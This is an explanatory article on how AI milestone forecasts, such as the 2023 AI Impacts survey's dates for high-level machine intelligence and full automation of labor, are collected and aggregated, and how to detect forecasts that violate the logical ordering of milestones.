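# Logical ordering of AI milestones and forecasts that violate it

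## What are AI milestones, and how are forecasts of them collected?

In October 2023, a large group of AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform human workers at every task by 2047. They put the 50% date for every occupation at 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

Both dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports the 2023 round of a survey series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The 2,778 participants had all published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. Their two dates seem to be in the wrong order. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over, yet the combined forecasts put almost 70 years between the two events. Whether this and similar AI forecasts are contradictory depends on what the participants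 were shown and how their answers were combined.

### Milestones

An AI milestone is an achievement described precisely enough for people to tell whether AI has reached it. Many milestones are narrow. The 2023 survey included 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and installing the electrical wiring in a new house. A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could accomplish it in less than a year, should it choose to. Other milestones covered a whole occupation, such as truck driver or surgeon.

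Two milestones covered human work in general. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were told to ignore tasks or occupations where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A shop that keeps its human sales staff out of habit or because the law requires it therefore delays neither milestone. Respondents were told to assume that human science continues "without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question.

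The text of the FAOL question rules out economic deployment as a requirement, but even careful readers miss the instruction about adoption. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organization RAND, describe FAOL as requiring deployment as well as capability. If it did, a long wait between HLMI and FAOL would be unremarkable, since firms can take decades to adopt a technology that already works.

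### Cumulative forecasts

Few people can honestly name a single year for something like this. What they can do is say how likely the milestone is by one year, by a later year, and so on. A curve that gives this probability for every year is a cumulative forecast. Here are six points from an invented one, which an imaginary forecaster made in 2026 about laundry-folding machines:

| Year | Probability of the milestone by then | Kind of question that would bring out this point |
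|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | Fixed probabilities |
| 2036 | 35% | Fixed years (10 years ahead) |
| 2040 | 50% | Fixed probabilities |
| 2046 | 65% | Fixed years (20 years ahead) |
| 2070 | 90% | Fixed probabilities |
| 2076 | 92% | Fixed years (50 years ahead) |

The median year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, here 2040. The forecaster thinks the machines are as likely to arrive after 2040 as by then, and gives a 10% chance that they will not have arrived by the end of 2070. The median is therefore not a prediction that they will arrive in 2040 itself. The survey's 2047 and 2116 are also median years.

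A cumulative forecast can flatten out but never fall, because if AI has reached a milestone by 2036, it has also reached it by 2046. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from about 200 participants whose probabilities fell for later years. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years. Their filter checked coherence only within a single milestone, and they had no comparable filter for people whose dates for two different milestones could not both be right.

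### Two ways to ask

The last column of the table shows the two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. In the fixed-years format, they see a set of time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability for each. For HLMI, the longest span was 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the team kept so that the rounds stayed comparable. The team randomly assigned half of the respondents to each format, and each person kept the same format throughout.

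The question format strongly affects the answers, although someone with a settled view would give points on the same curve either way. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years ahead among people who filled in years, and 34 years ahead among people who filled in probabilities for fixed years. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference, and it should lower confidence in the exact dates. It does not by itself explain the gap between 2047 and 2116, since the HLMI and FAOL groups each received both formats in roughly equal shares.

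### From many answers to one curve

An aggregate forecast is one cumulative forecast made from those of many people. Grace and colleagues built theirs in two steps. They first turned each person's three points into a complete curve, using the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, and picking the member of the family that came closest to the three points. Then they averaged the curves year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone by year t, the aggregate for n people is

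F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and its median year is the year t in which F(t) reaches 50%.

If three people give a milestone a 10%, 20% and 90% chance of being reached by 2040, the average is 40%, which none of them believes. The survey's 2047 date has the same problem. It is the year in which the average of 1,714 fitted curves reaches 50%, and a minority with extreme opinions can shift it. One alternative is to take the median, or middle value, for each year, which in the example is 20%. Adamczewski (2024) did this in a reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, but had very low confidence that it improves on the average. The AI Futures Project, a group that studies where AI is heading, takes the median of each forecaster's median in its own forecasting survey, as it explains in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

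The curve fitting is open to criticism too. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but not, in general, through three. Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives it 99.98%. Respondents only typed in numbers and never saw the curves fitted to them. Still, some fitting is unavoidable, because analysts can't average answers in years with answers in probabilities until they have turned both into curves. When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate barely moved, so the imperfect fit can't explain a 70-year gap.

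### The same people or separate groups

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants were asked about HLMI and others about FAOL, so nobody gave a date for both. The survey collected 1,714 usable answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that the team wanted to ask about more things than one person would sit through, so it sent most questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents. Because these groups were chosen at random, they were still fair samples of all respondents, though smaller.

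This design can show that the questions affect the answers, but not that a particular researcher holds two contradictory beliefs, because no researcher stated both. Two large groups formed at random should hold much the same opinions about the future, so if their answers lie decades apart, the likely cause is the difference in what they read. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may differ from those who didn't. But they were assigned to groups after they had opened the survey, so a bias in who replied would affect both groups alike. It could shift both dates but is unlikely to create a gap between them.

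Asking the same people about both milestones would instead test whether individuals contradict themselves, but the first answer can influence the second. A person who has just written 2047 for all tasks may notice that all occupations can hardly come later and adjust the second date to match. The analyst would then find a consistency caused by the questionnaire. The survey does allow some comparisons between one person's answers, because those who dated FAOL had first dated several single occupations.

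### Surveys, platforms and markets

AI Impacts paid its respondents $50, or gave them an equivalent reward, for what it estimated to be about 16 minutes of work. Careful thought earned no more than guessing, and respondents will never be held accountable for forecasts as distant as 2116. But they also had little to gain from misstating their views, and the team tested the wording by having trial respondents say aloud what they thought the questions meant as they worked through them. The answers are also getting old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still had to treat the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

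Forecasting platforms collect predictions and score them. The best known for AI questions is Metaculus, where anyone with an account can enter a probability, or a probability distribution over dates, and revise it at any time. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding when it has been answered and what the answer is. The site publishes a community prediction, which is the median of its users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. When a question resolves, users get points based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that this kind of score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points for entering 80%, but only about 21 for entering 90%, because a miss at 90% loses many more points. In tournaments,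 the better forecasters also share a cash prize. These incentives work well for questions that resolve within a year or so, but are weaker for a milestone that may be decades away, because the score arrives only when the question resolves.

In a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares in an outcome, using real or virtual money. For example, a share might pay one dollar if AI reaches some milestone before 2030 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance of reaching the milestone by then. A trader who believes the chance is 45% expects to gain 15 cents on each share and so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Because traders are motivated by profit, those with the most confidence and the most money influence the price more than the rest, whereas a survey counts each respondent once.

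### AGI and superintelligence

Much of the forecasting outside the AI Impacts surveys concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues use it mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. This is much less than HLMI requires, since HLMI covers every task and an AGI in their sense could still do some tasks worse than people. Metaculus defines AGI by lists of specific tests.

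The term HLMI is also defined in different ways. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, so a machine could qualify without being able to do physical work such as wiring a house. The forecasters in its 2025 survey had a median of 2030. Different definitions may therefore explain part of the gap between 2030 and 2047, in addition to the surveys having asked different people at different times. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that a 2019 follow-up survey of researchers also changed the wording, which makes many of its results hard to compare with those of the other surveys.

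Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but "far" is imprecise. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that HLMI already existed and to give the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years, and within thirty. It set no threshold for "vastly", but said that being vastly cheaper would be enough, so a machine no more capable than HLMI could qualify on price alone.

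## Which milestones must come no later than which others?

### From entailment to dates

Milestone A entails milestone B if, in every possible case in which AI has reached A, it has also reached B. A is then the stronger milestone and B the weaker. For example, FAOL entails the automation of surgery, because surgery is an occupation and FAOL arrives only when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

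A rule about dates follows. Take any year t. The futures in which AI has reached B by t include all those in which it has reached A by t, plus any in which it has reached B but not yet A. So

P(B by t) = P(A by t) + P(B but not A by t) ≥ P(A by t)

because the middle term cannot be negative. This is the ordering constraint. Someone who gives FAOL a 30% chance by 2060 must give the automation of surgery at least 30% by the same year. Since this holds for every year, the cumulative forecast for the weaker milestone can never lie below the one for the stronger. In the year when the curve for FAOL reaches 50%, the curve for surgery must already stand at 50% or more, so its median year is the same or earlier.

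The dates for surgery and FAOL may coincide, because surgery could be the last occupation that machines become able to do. The gap between them can also be any length. A forecaster can coherently date surgery to 2040 and FAOL to 2140, but cannot coherently date FAOL before surgery.

### Guaranteed, conditional and expected orders

The order of surgery and FAOL follows from their definitions alone. Such a constraint is strict, meaning that anyone whose forecast violates it has misread a definition or contradicted themselves.

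Other orders depend on a premise that the definitions leave open. For example, whether HLMI can come before FAOL depends on how occupations relate to tasks, which the survey did not specify. A forecaster who rejects the premise can put the dates in either order without contradiction, so anyone who alleges an inconsistency must first defend the premise.

Many milestone orders are only expectations. In 2023, researchers expected software work to come before robotics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they thought AI would probably be able to build a payment-processing website within ten years, but put the wiring of a house 17 years away. This order is a judgment about difficulty, and such judgments can be wrong. The same researchers put the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics 27 years away. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein,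 Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has since constructed a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. If house-wiring robots arrive after machines that solve such problems, the researchers will have been mistaken about the order but not incoherent.

Although the reverse order is expected, a machine could solve a famous open problem before it reaches another milestone on the survey's list, proving theorems publishable in top journals. Grace and colleagues worded the theorem milestone to require that a machine does this "routinely" and also comes up with the theorems, so one proof of somebody else's conjecture would not be enough, even if a top journal would publish it.

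### From all tasks to all occupations

Grace and colleagues say that people might naturally think of occupations as complex tasks, as composed of tasks, or as closely connected with one of these. Under either of the first two views, FAOL must come no later than HLMI. The third suggests only that the two milestones should be close together in time.

Suppose first that an occupation is itself a task. Working as a surgeon is then a task just as closing a wound is, only longer and more complicated. HLMI covers every task, so it covers every occupation and therefore implies FAOL. Katja Grace, the survey's first author, originally intended "task" to be this general. The definition of FAOL also uses the word this way when it describes machines that could "carry out the task" better and more cheaply, where "the task" is the occupation. On this reading, HLMI is the stronger milestone because it also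 covers tasks that are nobody's job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, HLMI guarantees a better and cheaper machine for each task. FAOL follows only if doing every task better and more cheaply amounts to doing the whole job better and more cheaply. Economists who study automation have reason to question this assumption. Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, asks whether it is enough to think of AI as automating tasks or whether "a richer notion of jobs" is needed. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of attempts to measure which jobs AI threatens, warns that a score that treats tasks as independent will misjudge the risk.

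One reason is the cost of coordination. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which every boundary between two jobs forces one worker to hand unfinished work to another. Because of these hand-overs, machines could be cheaper than a person at every task in an occupation but more expensive for the occupation as a whole. In an invented example, a bookkeeper does three tasks at a cost of $100 each, or $300 in all. Three specialized machines do them for $90 each, but each of the two hand-overs between machines costs $20, which brings the total to $310.

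Counting the handing over of work as a task only partly answers the bookkeeper example. HLMI does cover every task, not just those on official lists, which are incomplete. O*NET, the US database that breaks occupations down into tasks, cannot record everything that a good employee does, so a machine could master every entry for an occupation and still do the job badly. But machines might be better than people at handing work over and still do the job worse than one person who has nothing to hand over. To rule this out, one has to count "do all three together" as a task in its own right, which is the first reading again. The argument from HLMI to FAOL is therefore only as strong as the case for using "task" broadly.

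Responsibility raises a similar problem. Part of a project manager's job is to notice work that nobody has assigned and to answer for the result. Noticing and deciding count as tasks if "task" is defined broadly enough. Answering for the result may require a human for legal or social reasons, but both survey questions exclude such advantages of being human.

One failed task can ruin a whole job, but this poses no such threat. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* studies jobs whose overall quality is the product of the qualities of their separate tasks. If a machine does every task better than a person, it also does the whole job better. Dependence between tasks is a reason to expect partial automation to disappoint, but HLMI covers every task.

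Anyone who accepts that an occupation is a task, or that machines better than people at every part of an occupation are better at the whole, should expect FAOL no later than HLMI. The survey's median for HLMI is 2047, so on either premise its median for FAOL should be 2047 or earlier, but it is 2116. Those who reject both premises still have to explain why coordination would delay FAOL by 69 years when the machines would already be better than people at organizing work and designing other machines.

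### From all occupations to all tasks

Conversely, FAOL may entail HLMI for occupational tasks, meaning all tasks that belong to some occupation. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody can use a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In such jobs, every task has to succeed. If a machine can outperform people at an occupation only by outperforming them at each task in it, then HLMI for occupational tasks must come no later than FAOL. The survey's dates satisfy this constraint.

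So the same pair of dates breaks one constraint and satisfies the other. Someone who accepts both premises believes that machines will master all occupational tasks if and only if they master all occupations. The two milestones should then have the same cumulative forecast, and any gap between them is a violation. Adamczewski takes roughly this view, treating HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question that should in principle get the same answer. The dates 2047 and 2116 are coherent only for someone who denies that success at all tasks brings success at all occupations.

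The premise behind this reverse argument is also weaker than it looks. The cook has to get every step right, but a machine could do so without being better than a human cook at every step. Suppose a job has five tasks whose qualities multiply. A person who achieves 0.95 on each has an overall quality of 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A machine that achieves 0.99 on four tasks and only 0.90 on the fifth has an overall quality of about 0.86, so it does the job better than the person despite being worse at one task. FAOL does guarantee that machines can do every occupational task well enough for the job, but this is a weaker milestone than doing each one better and more cheaply than people.

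Demirer and colleagues give a reason why firms would give AI tasks that people do better. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. When AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, a person checks only the final output. Suppose that building the analysis takes a person 10 minutes, that AI needs 2 minutes for any step, and that every check takes 10. If AI did only the analysis, it would take 12 minutes including the check, so the person would be quicker. But if AI is already drafting the report, adding the analysis to the chain takes only 2 more minutes and no extra check. The firm then saves 8 minutes by giving AI the analysis, which is worthwhile if the time saved outweighs the added risk of a bad report.

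They found signs of this in data on how people use AI. AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the neighboring steps. The evidence is indirect, since for most occupations the team had to generate the order of the tasks with a language model, although business processes documented by practitioners showed the same pattern. In the model, a person still checks the end of each chain, so it describes something short of FAOL. The same reasoning would apply to unaided machines, because splitting a job between a machine and a person can be less efficient than letting the machine do a step it is weak at.

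In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among all manual tasks, so when machines take over some, the worker can spend more time on the rest. A machine might therefore beat a person who has ten duties but lose to a person who can concentrate on one.

Finally, some tasks belong to no job. The survey's list includes playing new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best human players. Machines could take over every occupation without being able to do this. FAOL therefore fully entails HLMI only if every task is part of some occupation, or if "every task" means only paid work. The comparison with "human workers" in the definition of HLMI suggests the paid-work reading but doesn't establish it.

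### Human-level AI and superintelligence

A machine that is superhuman at a single ability is also at least human-level at it. But definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence each cover many abilities, and the two lists need not match. Superintelligence entails human-level AI if its definition covers every ability in the human-level definition and sets a standard at least as high for each.

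The best-known definition of superintelligence falls slightly short of this. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes it from Bostrom's earlier book as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" permits exceptions, and one of them could be something that human-level AI requires.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, which is the ability to keep learning new information. Each ability contributes 10% to a score, and AGI requires 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage. A machine that far exceeded any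 human in the other nine abilities but stored no memories would score 90%, so it would not be AGI under this definition.

Whether such a system would be superintelligent depends on what "domains of interest" means. If the domains are the ten abilities, perhaps it would be, and superintelligence would have arrived before AGI. If they are fields such as medicine and engineering, it probably wouldn't be, because a doctor who forgets every patient is not superhuman at medicine. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the lack of memory storage as a form of amnesia that would severely limit a system despite a high overall score. The constraint is therefore likely to hold in practice, even though their wording doesn't guarantee it. They do say that some strategically important types of AI could arrive before or after AGI. The list that follows includes superintelligence, but they don't specify which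 types they mean.

Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by defining artificial superintelligence as an AGI with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks. Although "virtually" allows exceptions, the system must still be an AGI, so AGI cannot come later than superintelligence. They explicitly exclude AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as an aid to human thinking, likewise distinguishes superintelligence in the strict sense, which entails a form of AGI, from superintelligence in a single domain, which does not.

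One milestone can entail another even when both are defined in terms of "most" professions. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a milestone they also called HLMI. Their questionnaire defined superintelligence as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". A machine that surpasses everyone in a profession also does it at least as well as a typical human, so their superintelligence entails their HLMI, provided that "most" means the same thing both times. They later wrote that they should perhaps have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. For example, if there were 100 professions and the 60 smallest employed a fifth of all workers, a machine could master most professions without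 being able to do the jobs that most people do.

### How definitions stop being nested

HLMI and FAOL both require machines to be cheaper than people, but Hendrycks and colleagues' definitions of AGI and superintelligence do not. A superintelligence that cost a million dollars an hour to run could outperform every surgeon while FAOL was still far off. The survey's 39 single tasks have no cost limit either, but this doesn't prevent HLMI from entailing them, because it makes each task easier than it would be under HLMI.

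Some of the single tasks, however, impose limits that HLMI lacks. One is to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, and another is to beat the fastest runners over five kilometers with a two-legged robot. A machine that became better than any human Go player by training on a hundred million games would not meet the first requirement. HLMI requires machines to do better than people, so if people could never solve the open mathematical problem, a machine might be better than all of them and still fail to solve it.

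Physical work separates HLMI from most definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills out of their definition of AGI, and use "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. HLMI includes physical tasks, so it entails the corresponding milestone for cognitive tasks alone, but not the reverse. It doesn't quite entail AGI, because its definition refers to machines in the plural, and a thousand specialized machines might satisfy it together, whereas AGI is usually a single system. HLMI entails AGI only if somebody could combine those machines into one.

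The human standard varies even within a single survey. In Grace and colleagues' list, the machine has to match the median employee at folding laundry, a novice at an unfamiliar computer game, and a team of experts at translating a newly discovered language. HLMI refers only to unspecified "human workers". The standard can also shift over time. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as their tools improve, and that in the extreme case humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. They therefore compare superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A machine could pass that test and still fall short of a milestone that compares it with people using the AI tools of 2035.

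Occupations change too. Demirer and colleagues expect firms to regroup the steps that AI doesn't take over into new jobs. FAOL's definition covers "all occupations" but doesn't specify whether these are today's or future ones. A forecaster who takes HLMI to cover today's tasks and FAOL to cover future occupations can coherently date FAOL after HLMI, even if every occupation is a task.

Some milestones don't require machines to do every task. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 296 researchers when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. HLMI entails this milestone, but the milestone doesn't entail HLMI, because "almost all" leaves some tasks out. Measures that average over tasks can also be high when machines can't do some of them. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) rates each occupation by adding up the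 automation probabilities of its tasks, weighted by importance. An occupation can get a high rating even if machines can't do one minor task at all, and it then wouldn't count as automated under FAOL. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most" economically valuable work but, as Sarma and colleagues point out, doesn't define "most", so nobody can tell which of these milestones entails AGI in that sense.

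Other definitions concern what AI has done in the economy instead of what it could do. AI must be able to do a task before it can be adopted for it, but adoption may not follow. Neither profit nor general intelligence reliably indicates the other. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent.

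A last mismatch concerns the background assumptions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Even if HLMI entails FAOL, the constraint between the two answers is then looser:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption)

A respondent who sees a 20% risk of disruption and gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 has to give FAOL at least a 40% chance by then, rather than at least 50%.

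The table applies these conditions to specific pairs of milestones, with the same background assumptions for both. It leaves out Metaculus's AGI questions, whose lists of tests are not nested either.

| If AI has reached this | it has also reached this | Premise needed | Is the constraint strict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL | Automation of surgery, or of any other single occupation | None | Yes |
| HLMI | FAOL | Every occupation is a task, or winning all its tasks means winning the occupation | No |
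| FAOL | HLMI for occupational tasks | A machine can win an occupation only by winning each of its tasks | No |
| FAOL | HLMI | The same, and every task belongs to some occupation | No |
| HLMI | Almost all economically relevant tasks, as in Zhang and colleagues | None | Yes |
| HLMI | Beating the best Go players after equally few games | The limit on training games is part of the task | No |
| HLMI | AGI as defined by Hendrycks and colleagues | One system can combine the skills of all the machines | No |
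| Superintelligence as defined by Genewein and colleagues | AGI as they define it | None | Yes |
| Superintelligence as defined by Müller and Bostrom | HLMI as they define it | "Most professions" means the same in both definitions | No |
| Superintelligence in "virtually all domains" | AGI as defined by Hendrycks and colleagues | None of the ten abilities is among the exceptions | No |
| Wiring a house | Building a payment-processing website | No entailment; researchers merely expected this order | No constraint |

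## How can an ordering violation be detected in medians and averages?

### One forecaster

Forecasters and journalists rarely publish full curves. More often they give a few dates, such as the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. These dates are percentiles, and the 50th percentile is the median.

If A entails B and a forecaster's curve for A reaches 10% in 2040, the curve for B must reach 10% by then. The same holds for any other percentage, so every percentile of B's date, including the median, must be no later than the same percentile of A's.

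One reversed percentile is enough to prove a violation, but a correct order at one percentile clears only that percentile. Here is an invented forecaster whose medians look fine:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker milestone (B) | 2035 | 2042 | 2075 |
| Stronger milestone (A) | 2031 | 2048 | 2070 |

This forecaster gives A a 10% chance by 2031 and B less than 10%, which is inconsistent if A guarantees B. The forecast also has A reaching 90% before B. Neither problem is visible from the medians alone.

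Analysts can measure a violation in years or in percentage points, and a small gap in points can be a large gap in years. If both curves rise by half a point a year, a 5-point gap between them is a 10-year gap. If the curve for B levels off at 49%, B has no median year, even though its curve may be only a few points below the curve for A. The gap in points is usually more informative because it also limits how many people can be coherent.

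### The same people answer both questions

Suppose everyone in a group gives coherent curves for both milestones. In any year, each person's probability for B is at least as high as their probability for A, so the same is true of the group's averages. The averaged curves are therefore in the right order at every percentile. This works because the average for one event depends only on the probabilities people gave to that event, a property that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls eventwise independence.

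The medians of their medians for A and B are also in order. Let m be the middle value of their median years for A. At least half of the group put A's median at m or earlier. Because they are coherent, the same people put B's median at m or earlier, so the middle value for B cannot be later than m.

If the medians or the averages are in the wrong order, at least one person must therefore be incoherent. The averaged curves also give a minimum share of incoherent people. Suppose that in some year the average for A is 20 points above the average for B. Coherent people add nothing to this excess or reduce it. An incoherent person's own excess is at most 100 points, reached by giving A 100% and B 0%. So at least 20% of the group must be incoherent, or at least 40% if nobody's own excess is above 50 points.

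The reverse inference fails. Three invented forecasters gave these median years:

| | Weaker milestone | Stronger milestone | In the right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 2030 | 2060 | Yes |
| Forecaster 2 | 2042 | 2040 | No |
| Forecaster 3 | 2052 | 2050 | No |

The middle dates, 2042 and 2050, are in the right order. So are the earliest dates (2030 and 2040) and the latest (2052 and 2060), yet two of the three people contradict themselves. Three coherent people could have given the same six dates by answering 2030 and 2040, 2042 and 2050, and 2052 and 2060. With a hundred forecasters, 99 could contradict themselves in this way and the sorted dates would still be in the right order.

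### Randomly separated groups

In the AI Impacts survey, no respondent dated both HLMI and FAOL, so we can't compare one person's two answers. Statisticians face the same difficulty in drug trials, where each patient gets either the drug or a placebo and nobody can observe how that patient would have responded to the other. They treat each person as having two outcomes, only one of which is observed. In a survey, the unobserved outcome is the answer a respondent would have given to the other question.

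In *Treatment effects on ordinal outcomes*, Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015) worked out what such experiments can reveal when the outcomes have a natural order, as dates do. They proved that the largest gap in the wrong direction between the two groups' cumulative distributions equals the smallest share of people with reversed outcomes that is consistent with those distributions. If there is no such gap, the data are compatible with a population in which everyone is coherent.

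One of their numerical examples works well as a survey. Suppose that one random group dates the weaker milestone and another the stronger, with these results:

| Median year | Weaker milestone | Stronger milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 40% of group | 20% of group |
| 2040 to 2060 | 20% | 60% |
| After 2060 | 40% | 20% |

The median answer falls between 2040 and 2060 in both groups, so comparing medians doesn't reveal a violation. But 80% of the second group expect the stronger milestone by 2060, while only 60% of the first group expect the weaker one by then. At least 20% of people would therefore put the stronger milestone in an earlier period than the weaker one. The share could be as high as 60%, and it would be 36% if people's two answers were unrelated.

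More respondents would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the hidden answers. *What's the Harm?* (2022), which studies the share of people whom a treatment leaves worse off, shows that an experiment can determine that share exactly only in degenerate cases. However, an analyst could find the minimum separately for each region or career stage and combine the results, which may give a higher minimum than the whole sample does.

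The AI Impacts survey allows this kind of check without fitted curves, because its fixed-years questions asked about both milestones 20 years ahead. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the average probability was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, a gap of 22 points. If HLMI entails FAOL, and if respondents made the same background assumptions for both, then, apart from sampling error, at least 22% of these researchers would have given an incoherent pair of answers.

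### What chance can explain

Random assignment can put more optimists in one group than in the other, but chance is not a credible explanation for the 22-point gap. In the fixed-years format, about 860 people answered the HLMI question and about 390 answered the FAOL question. Chance matters most when opinions are as far apart as possible, with half of the people at 0% and half at 100%. Even then, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a chance difference, would be about 3 points. The actual gap is seven times as large.

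Median years are noisier when a curve is nearly flat, because a small error in the probabilities can move the median a long way. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the averaged FAOL curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and another 733 to reach 80%. Grace and colleagues compared their 2022 and 2023 rounds using the fixed-probabilities answers, with the most extreme ones trimmed, and found that the FAOL date had moved earlier by between 13 and 62 years. For HLMI the range was only 8 to 17 years. A ten-year gap between two such dates could easily be noise, but noise could not explain a gap of more than 60 years that recurs in three survey rounds.

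Averages of the dates are almost useless here. Among people who answered in years, the average time to a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The team had entered "never" as 100 million years, so in a group of this size each such answer added about a quarter of a million years to the average. Three such answers are enough to explain the figure. If chance had put those three people in the other group, the order of the two averages might have been reversed.

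Survey plots usually show sampling error as a band around the averaged curve. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) computed theirs by bootstrapping in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 round. They drew a new sample at random from their respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, recalculated the average, and repeated this 10,000 times. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of opinion, which is far wider. Adamczewski found that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. So two averages can be clearly in the wrong order even when opinions in the two groups overlap almost completely.

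### False alarms

In the cases so far, the two aggregates came from the same people or from random groups, and the analyst treated both milestones alike. Without these conditions, coherent forecasters can produce aggregates in the wrong order.

In the simplest case, different people choose to answer each question. Suppose an optimist expects the weaker milestone in 2030 and the stronger in 2035, while a pessimist expects them in 2045 and 2060. If the optimist answers only the question about the stronger milestone and the pessimist only the one about the weaker, the published dates will be 2035 for the stronger and 2045 for the weaker. Differences between groups can be large enough for this to matter. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates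 in North America.

Old forecasts are a further problem on forecasting platforms, where people pick their own questions. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post about linked questions on Metaculus, points out that keeping all of one's forecasts up to date is hard. Someone who moves their forecast for the stronger milestone to an earlier date after a surprising result, but forgets to update the weaker one, leaves a reversed pair on the site without ever having believed that order.

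Curve fitting can also create a violation that was not in the answers. For example, Adamczewski's respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gives it 99.98%. If this person had also given a weaker milestone a 90% chance within 140 years, and the curve for that answer fitted well, the weaker milestone would have a fitted probability of only a little over 90% at 150 years. The stronger milestone would then appear more likely than the weaker one, although the answers were in the right order. In the poor fits that Adamczewski examined, the worst error was always at the 10% or the 90% point. A reversal that appears only at those points is therefore more suspect than one at the median, and the raw answers can show whether it is real.

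A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually. As *Forecasting AI Progress* acknowledges, this misrepresents anyone who thinks a milestone may never arrive. Far in the future, the fitted curves are a poor guide to what such people believe, so a crossing there is weak evidence of an ordering violation.

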